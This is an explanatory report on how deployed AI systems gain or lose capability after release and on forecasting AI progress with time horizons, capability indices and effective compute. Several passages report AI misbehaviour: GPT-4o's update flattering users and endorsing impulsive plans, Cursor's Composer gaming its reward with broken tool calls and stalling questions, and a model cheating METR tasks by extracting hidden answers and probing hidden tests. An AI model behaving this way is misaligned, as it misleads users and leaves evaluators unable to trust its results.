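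Forecasters also can't safely add together the expected gains from better harnesses and better models. Suppose a harness improves this year's model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, and next year's model will use ten times as much compute. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 100. If next year's model has learned in training what the harness used to provide, the true figure could be closer to 10. It could also exceed 100, because some aids work better on stronger models, as chain of thought did on the larger versions of PaLM. Forecasters can find out by running both models with and without the harness on the same tasks, which is the minimum that Zhang and colleagues recommend for any comparison of agents.

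## How a system's power changes after release

A model does not gain skills by itself while its weights stay fixed. If a million users corrected a chatbot's arithmetic today, the model would be just as likely to make the same mistakes tomorrow. But a deployed system can gain or lose power in other ways. The provider can replace the weights, a customer can fine-tune them, the harness can store more information, and people can give the system more access or computation, or run more copies of it.

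| Change | Who can make it | Main cost | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | the provider | training and testing, from hours to months | go back to the old weights, if the provider kept them |
| Fine-tuning | customers of a tuning service, or anyone who has the weights | examples and computation, usually far less than for pre-training | return to the original copy, or remove the added weights |
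| Stored memory | users, through the harness | storage and longer prompts | delete the entries |
| Access, computation and copies | the provider or the customer | the price of each run, and the risk of misuse | withdraw them, though this does not reverse what the system has already done |

### New weights under an old name

Users often can't tell when a provider has replaced a model's weights, because the product keeps its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in about a year the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Each update involved new post-training. OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it before launch.

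AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has measured how much two checkpoints with the same name can differ. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours by AISI's estimate. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that the model finished this range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI then received a newer checkpoint and published its scores in May in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

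| Range | Checkpoint in the April report | Newer checkpoint in the May report |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | none | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65% (at 95% confidence), and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time. Results on the second range, Cooling Tower, strengthen the case for a real improvement. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts there, the combined totals are 3 of 20 and 9 of 20, a gap that chance would produce about 8% of the time. This calculation is crude because it treats the two ranges as equally hard.

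Epoch AI, using a broader collection of cyber benchmarks, found the early checkpoint very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the later one much stronger, so the improvement is probably real. AISI does not say what training came between the two checkpoints. Neither range has active defenders or penalises a model for setting off alarms, so their scores can't show how either checkpoint would do against a well-defended network.

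Mythos Preview may not have improved after its release. Epoch AI describes the early version as an internal checkpoint and the stronger one as the version Anthropic gave its partners on April 7. If that is right, AISI's first test, run before deployment, measured a weaker model than the partners received. AISI concludes that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what leading models can do. Because this applies both before and after release, a test report should identify the checkpoint as well as the product.

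### Changed behaviour or lost capability

An update can also make a service worse, or seem to. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at classifying numbers as prime or not fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many readers took this as proof that the model had deteriorated.

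In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported that the test was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Both versions usually answered without doing the divisions needed to check. A change in which answer the model guessed had therefore looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

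Some researchers have argued that a model may have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. They have also said that chatbots acquire their capabilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly changes which ones show. This second claim was a reasonable summary in 2023, but it is too simple for later models, which can learn new things in post-training.

Chen and colleagues revised their paper and added tests. On a mixture of primes and composites, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the later one. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on an evenly split set, and Narayanan and Kapoor had found that the March version did no better than such a model. Their choice of composites may explain part of the disagreement, since they left out every number with a factor below 30, which removed all the easy cases.

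The programming results show more clearly that behaviour and capability can move in opposite directions. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code even though the prompt asked for code only. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. The June version wrote better programs, but any software that ran its answers unedited would have stopped working.

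The same update improved a different program, which used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and required replies in a fixed format. The March version of GPT-4 often failed to produce that format. After the update, the program's share of correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. Zou says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to tell whether the models are getting better or worse in general.

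Some of the losses did affect what users could get done. In March, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 56.6 percentage points on a task about happy numbers, a class of whole numbers defined by a simple repeated calculation. By June, the same request raised it by only 3.2 points. If a capability means success at a stated rate under stated conditions, GPT-4 had lost this one under that prompt. The June version may still have been able to do the calculation with a better prompt, but Chen and colleagues did not search for one.

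Within days of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, users noticed that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update.

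OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen the problem, and that night it reduced much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A few lines of text had helped a lot, which suggests that the model could still give balanced answers and that the update had mainly changed how often it did. This did not make the harm any smaller, because many people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

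### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Many providers also let customers change a model's weights by fine-tuning it on their own examples, such as a law firm's past contracts. Full fine-tuning continues the ordinary training loop and can change every weight. It needs memory for each weight and its slope, and it produces a complete new copy of the model. If the model has 7 billion weights at two bytes each, each customer's copy takes up 14 gigabytes.

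Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A network stores most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA replaces a matrix *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

Only *B* and *A* change during training. If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, *B* is 4,096 × *r* and *A* is *r* × 4,096. Their product *BA* is the same size as *W*, so the program can add the two. The rank *r* limits how varied the change can be, and α sets its overall strength.

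For a rank of 8, the numbers to train are

- full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- LoRA: (4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39% as many.

The share grows in proportion to the rank and reaches 6.25% at a rank of 128. The method mostly saves memory and storage, because every training example still has to pass through the frozen weights. According to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, such an addition takes about as much memory as a short phone video, and Google's Vertex AI service lets customers adapt Gemini models with this method. A customer can undo the change by removing *BA*, and a provider can serve many customers from one copy of *W*.

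### When fine-tuning adds, exposes or erases

After fine-tuning, as after reinforcement learning, a higher score may reflect a new ability or more reliable use of an old one. Giving the original model many attempts helps to distinguish the two in both cases. Questions about events after the original training ended are a clean test for added knowledge, since the model can answer them only by guessing or from what it learned later.

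*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) used that test on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. The researchers continued its pre-training on new text, with either full training or LoRA at different ranks, and asked it questions about events before and after its original cut-off. The smallest ranks did slightly worse than full training, and the higher ranks matched it or did slightly better. These results suggest that how much a model can learn through LoRA depends on the rank, at least for facts in a model with a billion parameters, whereas the publication *Transformer* describes LoRA as suitable only for small updates. The results don't show that a customer could teach a model a demanding skill such as medical diagnosis this way.

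Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing abilities. Many abilities depend on the same weights, so changing those weights to fit new examples can make the model worse at things it could already do, and nothing in the new examples corrects the damage. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* measured it by training BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on several language tasks one after another. In five repetitions, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found these results:

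| Method | Average loss on earlier tasks | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19.9 points | 64.5% |
| LoRA | 0.6 points | 59.5% |

LoRA prevented nearly all the forgetting but still ended with lower accuracy than full fine-tuning, so the model must have learned the tasks less well to begin with. Full fine-tuning could be the better choice for a customer who needs only the newest task.

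But LoRA does not always protect old knowledge. *Dynamic Context-oriented Decomposition for Task-aware Low-rank Adaptation* (2025) describes fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics and then testing it on NQ Open, a set of factual questions. The model's score fell from 14.99 to 3.13 with full fine-tuning and to 1.91 with LoRA. A low rank restricts how varied a change can be, but the change can still be large enough to affect every answer. The paper's variant of LoRA, which chooses the trainable parts of each matrix more carefully, kept more of the factual knowledge and learned the new tasks better than ordinary LoRA.

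Part of that fall may come from a change in behaviour. A model that has just been trained on long mathematical solutions may stop giving the short answers that a factual quiz requires, even if it still has the facts. The scores alone can't distinguish this from lost knowledge, but adding a few sample answers to the prompt would help, because they would show the model the format without giving it the facts. Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing old training material in with the new.

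### Weights that anyone can download

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, the provider can refuse the job or close the account. This control disappears once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then copy the file, run it without contacting the developer and train it further.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, because it has no access to the computers that hold the copies. It can take down the download page, release a safer version or sue someone who breaks the licence, but none of these stops an existing copy from working. The classifiers that a provider uses to block dangerous requests are separate programs, so people who run the weights themselves can leave them out. The model's trained tendency to refuse such requests is stored in the weights, but further training can weaken it. When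 OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, it could restore the old version for every user within about a day. If it had published the updated weights, it could only have asked people to stop using them.

Outsiders can also make a released model much more capable. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, built its model Composer 2.5 from the open weights of Kimi 2.5. Cursor followed the recipe for its previous model, continuing pre-training on a large collection of code and then using reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own harness. Composer 2.5 ranked third on testing company Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, and first on one of its difficult software benchmarks. The harness probably contributed to these results, but no test of Kimi 2.5 at its release could have measured them. Modifying a model on this scale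 takes skilled staff and a lot of computation, though a hobbyist can train a small LoRA addition.

### Memory

Chatbots that appear to remember a user do so without changing their weights. Transformer explains that Claude stores information from chats in a separate database and consults it when needed. The harness saves notes, searches them in a later conversation and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Suppose a coding agent spends twenty steps discovering that a project's tests need a particular setting. If the harness saves that fact, the agent can start the next day's work with it, and its success rate on that project may rise.

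Users can build up a system's memory by using the product, and a company can build one for all its staff by adding its manuals to a searchable collection. This memory takes up storage and space in the prompt. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 2 million tokens at once, or roughly 25 novels, but the provider has to process the text again for each new task unless it saves intermediate results.

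A note can supply a fact or a procedure, but it can't easily supply a skill that nobody can put into words, such as recognising a faulty weld in a photograph. Bad notes can also lower performance. OpenAI found that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that they generally did. Deleting the notes restores the earlier system exactly.

### Access, computation and copies

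A provider can change a model's effects by changing who may use it and for what. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on October 6 that security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to the company's most capable models, with fewer of the usual blocks on cyber work. A professional who moved up a level could immediately do more with the same weights. Anthropic can withdraw the access just as quickly, but it can't take back what the professional has already learned or built.

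More computation can raise a model's success rate on a single task. AISI normally limits its short cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under this limit, and it solved the sixth in every attempt when the limit was removed. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most that AISI allowed, and AISI expected further gains with more. A customer with a larger budget than the testers may therefore get better results from the same model than the testers reported.

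A system can lose power in the same way. For six weeks in March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Code complained that it had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the models' weights had not changed and that customers who called the models directly were unaffected. Anthropic had instead made three changes to the Claude Code product. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that on March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, and that it reversed this on April 7. The second change, on March 26, introduced a fault in how the product handled stored text. The third, on April 16, added an instruction to write less, which made the code worse.

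Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but at first the problems did not appear in its tests or its staff's own use. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. An outside tester who saw only the finished product could easily have attributed the decline to the model's weights.

Extra copies can make up for a weaker model. Take AISI's two success rates on The Last Ones at face value and assume that attempts are independent. Three attempts by the earlier checkpoint then have a

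1 − 0.7³ = 66%

chance of at least one success, compared with 60% for one attempt by the newer checkpoint. The three attempts could use up to 300 million tokens where the single one could use up to 100 million, so the customer pays for the difference with computation. On a real network, each failed attempt might also alert the defenders.

Ten copies of an AI system can do roughly ten times as much in a day as one copy if the work divides into separate jobs, such as checking thousands of files. They help much less if each step depends on the one before. Anyone who controls the hardware or can pay the provider can add copies in minutes, without further training, and stop them just as quickly.

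### How far learning from use has reached products

In continual learning, an AI system updates its weights over time without forgetting, much as a new colleague can remember a correction and do better the next day. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that developers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By the autumn of that year, products had partly achieved it, mainly through frequent updates by the provider.

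Cursor has gone further than most companies in training a released model on user feedback. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor uses the accepted and rejected suggestions for reinforcement learning. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that one model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful to a programmer but is closer to a change of behaviour than to a new skill.

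Cursor later applied the method to its coding agent, Composer. It released a new checkpoint every five hours, according to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less. At that release pace, a model that takes a week to test is about 33 checkpoints old when the test ends.

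Training on live feedback also caused problems like the one OpenAI had with thumbs-up ratings. Composer learned to make broken tool calls, which let it avoid a penalty, and to ask unnecessary questions, which postponed edits that users might reject. Cursor noticed the problems through monitoring and changed the reward. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, so two customers using the same product would have models with different weights.

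Manufacturers have a strong reason to want continual learning, because their products change and their machines generate too much data to keep. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The methods had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones still in production. They cut cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (Automation World, June 2026) announced a continual learning feature in MVTec's commercial image-inspection software. These tasks are narrow and have clear right answers, which makes it easier to check after each update that the model has not forgotten anything.

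A general assistant that learns separately from each user would be harder to control. Transformer points out that malicious users could teach such a model to be racist, and that well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. Google's Titans, a research design from December 2024, limits this risk by keeping the main model frozen and letting only a small memory module change its weights in response to surprising input. If products adopt such designs, a system could gain abilities after release without anyone issuing an update, and initially identical copies could develop different skills.

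## Forecasting whole systems: trends, inputs and expert judgement

New weights, better harnesses, bigger budgets and extra copies can all change what AI systems do within the same year, and nobody can forecast each one separately for every developer. People forecasting AI progress as a whole therefore extend a trend in measured results, project the inputs to new models, or ask experts. Unlike a scaling law, which describes models that one developer trained in one way, these methods have to cover models that rival companies built in different and mostly undisclosed ways.

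### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the leading models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

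METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then runs each model six times on every task, and a program scores the results. Finally, it fits a curve to the model's chance of success *p* on a task that takes people a time *t*, which can be written as

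*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, METR found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum thread by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8 and the following success rates:

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
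|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the results.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the task, so an employee who knows the project would often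 be faster.

### Where the measure stops working

A curve can locate the 50% point only if the model fails a good number of tasks. By 2026 the leading models were solving most of METR's tasks, few of which were long enough to be difficult for them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Cheating made the problem worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

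| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | far beyond the reliable range |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that difference represents a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the three values robust. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so in this case it was using the trend to check the measurement.

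*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tests that METR released on November 20, 2026, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

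### How firm the trend is

Time horizons grow 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, and eightfold if they double every four months, the figure that several analysts now use for the recent trend. Both doubling times depend on how long tasks take humans, which METR knows only approximately.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, so the line on a logarithmic graph moves up but its slope, which determines the doubling time, stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may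 have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test for without more data.

A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would require. Leading models passed this range some time ago, so recent doublings should be more comparable with one another than with earlier ones.

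### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't support a long trend either, because models tend to saturate it within one to three years. Epoch AI deals with this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the model's capability *c*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*)))

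Each benchmark has its own difficulty *d* and steepness *a*. A fitting program estimates these together with the models' capabilities, using whatever scores exist. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

In an invented example, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has 150, and both have a steepness of 0.2. A model with an ECI of 140 would score 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with an ECI of 150 would score 98% and 50%. Anyone who looked only at the easy benchmark would see a 10-point improvement and might conclude that progress was slowing. In Epoch AI's published data, GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of 138.8, scored 8% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and a version of GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 142.0, scored 19%.

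The highest ECI rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Among the models that METR has tested, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which agrees well with the direct estimates, but only in the range where both measures work.

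Neither measure separates learned gains from engineered ones. METR tries each model on some practice tasks, picks a harness that suits it and fixes faults before the main test, so the horizon reflects both the model and the harness. The ECI draws on benchmark scores that also depend on the test set-up. Pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools all raise the same trend line. A forecaster can extend that line without knowing how much each contributed, but would get no warning that gains from one of them were about to run out.

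### From benchmark tasks to research work

OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

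Naam compared such data with what the benchmarks would predict. He found an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Converting ECI scores into METR horizons gave values 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had expected a gap, since an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than METR's test subjects, but the gap Naam found is larger. He also argues that the gap is widening, because the real horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

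The gap is convincing evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as a description of office work. The growth rate is less certain. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If the work gets harder every month, an agent's success rate can stay flat while its ability rises. An 80% success rate is also a demanding threshold for comparison. OpenAI's agents already completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon would be in hours rather than minutes. On real work, success seems to fall much more slowly with task length than in METR's results, with even short tasks often failing for reasons unrelated to their length.

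### Effective compute

Projecting inputs avoids the question of how to measure ability, at least to begin with. Training compute is the easiest input to project, because chips and data centres take time to build and analysts can count them. Developers also learn to get more from each operation. If this year's methods reach last year's results with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of three. Effective compute is the product:

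effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a model trained in two years' time would be like one trained today with 225 times as much compute. Three was long a standard estimate of the growth in efficiency. Epoch AI's later estimate is six, with a range from 1 to 50:

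| Yearly growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | After two years | Time to a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 5 | 25 | 4.3 years |
| 3 | 15 | 225 | 2.6 years |
| 6 | 30 | 900 | 2.0 years |
| 50 | 250 | 62,500 | 1.3 years |

If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, the 1,000-fold increase in effective compute arrives about half a year sooner. The range of the efficiency estimate matters far more. After two years, its top end gives 2,500 times as much effective compute as its bottom end. An error in the compute forecast matters little by comparison. If compute grew fourfold or sixfold a year instead of fivefold, with efficiency growing threefold, the 1,000-fold increase would take 2.8 or 2.4 years. Multiplying the hardware forecast by the efficiency estimate therefore loses most of the hardware forecast's precision.

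### When the gains multiply

Multiplying is legitimate if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Often it doesn't. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as *aC*^(−β) with the old method and as *a*′*C*^(−β′) with the new one. Setting the new loss equal to the old loss at a larger compute *GC* gives the efficiency gain *G*:

*G* = (*a*/*a*′)^(1/β) × *C*^(β′/β − 1)

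If β and β′ are equal, *G* is the same at every level of compute. If β is 0.15 and β′ is 0.165, *G* grows in proportion to *C*^0.1, so the gain is about 1.6 times as large for a model with 100 times the compute. A forecaster who measured the gain on small models would underestimate it for large ones. The same problem appeared in chess, where the measured improvement in software depended on which machine ran the comparison.

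The factors must also not overlap. If an efficiency estimate already includes better data and post-training, a separate factor for post-training would count post-training twice. A one-time enhancement must be counted once, not every year. If a new harness has the same effect as five times the compute, the total after two years of 15-fold annual growth is 225 × 5 = 1,125, not 225 × 25. The enhancement must also improve the ability being forecast, as a calculator does for arithmetic but not for writing.

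The two inputs are also linked, because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms. If growth in the supply of chips slowed, efficiency gains would probably slow too.

Even with a perfect forecast of effective compute, forecasters would need a loss or an index to link compute to test scores, and further steps to predict what the systems will do at work. The input method therefore also needs a trend in results, and is mainly useful for checking whether that trend can continue.

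### AI as an input to its own development

By late 2026 the assumption of steady efficiency growth had come into question. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's capability index, the rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

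METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On that estimate, without AI, Anthropic's pace would have been only about 1.2 times the earlier pace. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The analysis leaves open how much came from AI. Outsiders cannot easily reconcile the two accounts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

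Anthropic's staff had given much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait as long for a training run to finish.

If METR is right, a forecast that multiplies by a fixed factor of three or six each year will be too low while the feedback lasts. METR saw no strong bottleneck that would stop the feedback within 12 months, but said it had changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in the conclusion.

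### The record of expert forecasts

Experts can account for things that no trend includes, such as an approaching chip shortage or a method that has just begun to work. Their record on AI since 2025 is mixed, and the best-documented errors were underestimates.

On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any AI model would have at the end of the year. The longest at the time of her forecast was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) judged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative, since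 one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach her median.

Cotra may have judged her forecast too harshly. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is above Cotra's median but within her 80th percentile. It doesn't settle whether she was too harsh, because it is an extrapolation beyond METR's older tasks.

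The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of AI experts and of people with a strong forecasting record, found a similar bias. Its median expert substantially underestimated recent progress on benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. Forecasts of AI's effect on research were also too low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

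The best-known forecast that erred in the other direction is "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It described AI systems that automate AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027, and it included numbers that readers could check. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change predicted to take 12 months would take 18.

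Grades like this can change quickly. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, commenters in tdo's thread pointed out that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while a curve in "AI 2027" reached four hours by the end of the year. One took this as strong evidence against the curve and didn't expect an eightfold improvement in time. According to Naam, Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early. But Naam also finds that the scenario overstates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. The forecast was fairly good for the benchmark and very poor for the work it was supposed to represent, although its authors had said that the two might differ.

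### Was Mythos Preview above the trend?

The release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested these methods on a single model. Anthropic compared it with earlier Claude models on an internal version of the ECI and found it clearly above the trend. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, replied that the model was close to the trend on Epoch AI's own index.

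Anthropic started from Epoch AI's method and most of its public records but added many private benchmarks. Its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to a summary of the model's system card headed *Epoch AI*. Few models have scores on both the public and the private benchmarks, so the two sets are only weakly linked, and scores on Anthropic's scale and Epoch AI's are not directly comparable.

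The reference line differs too. Anthropic compared the model with the trend in earlier Claude models, while Epoch AI's frontier trend includes every developer's best models. Suppose Claude models had always been five points behind the frontier and both trends rose by 14 points a year. A new Claude model six points above the Claude trend would be five months ahead of it, but only one point, or less than a month, ahead of the frontier trend.

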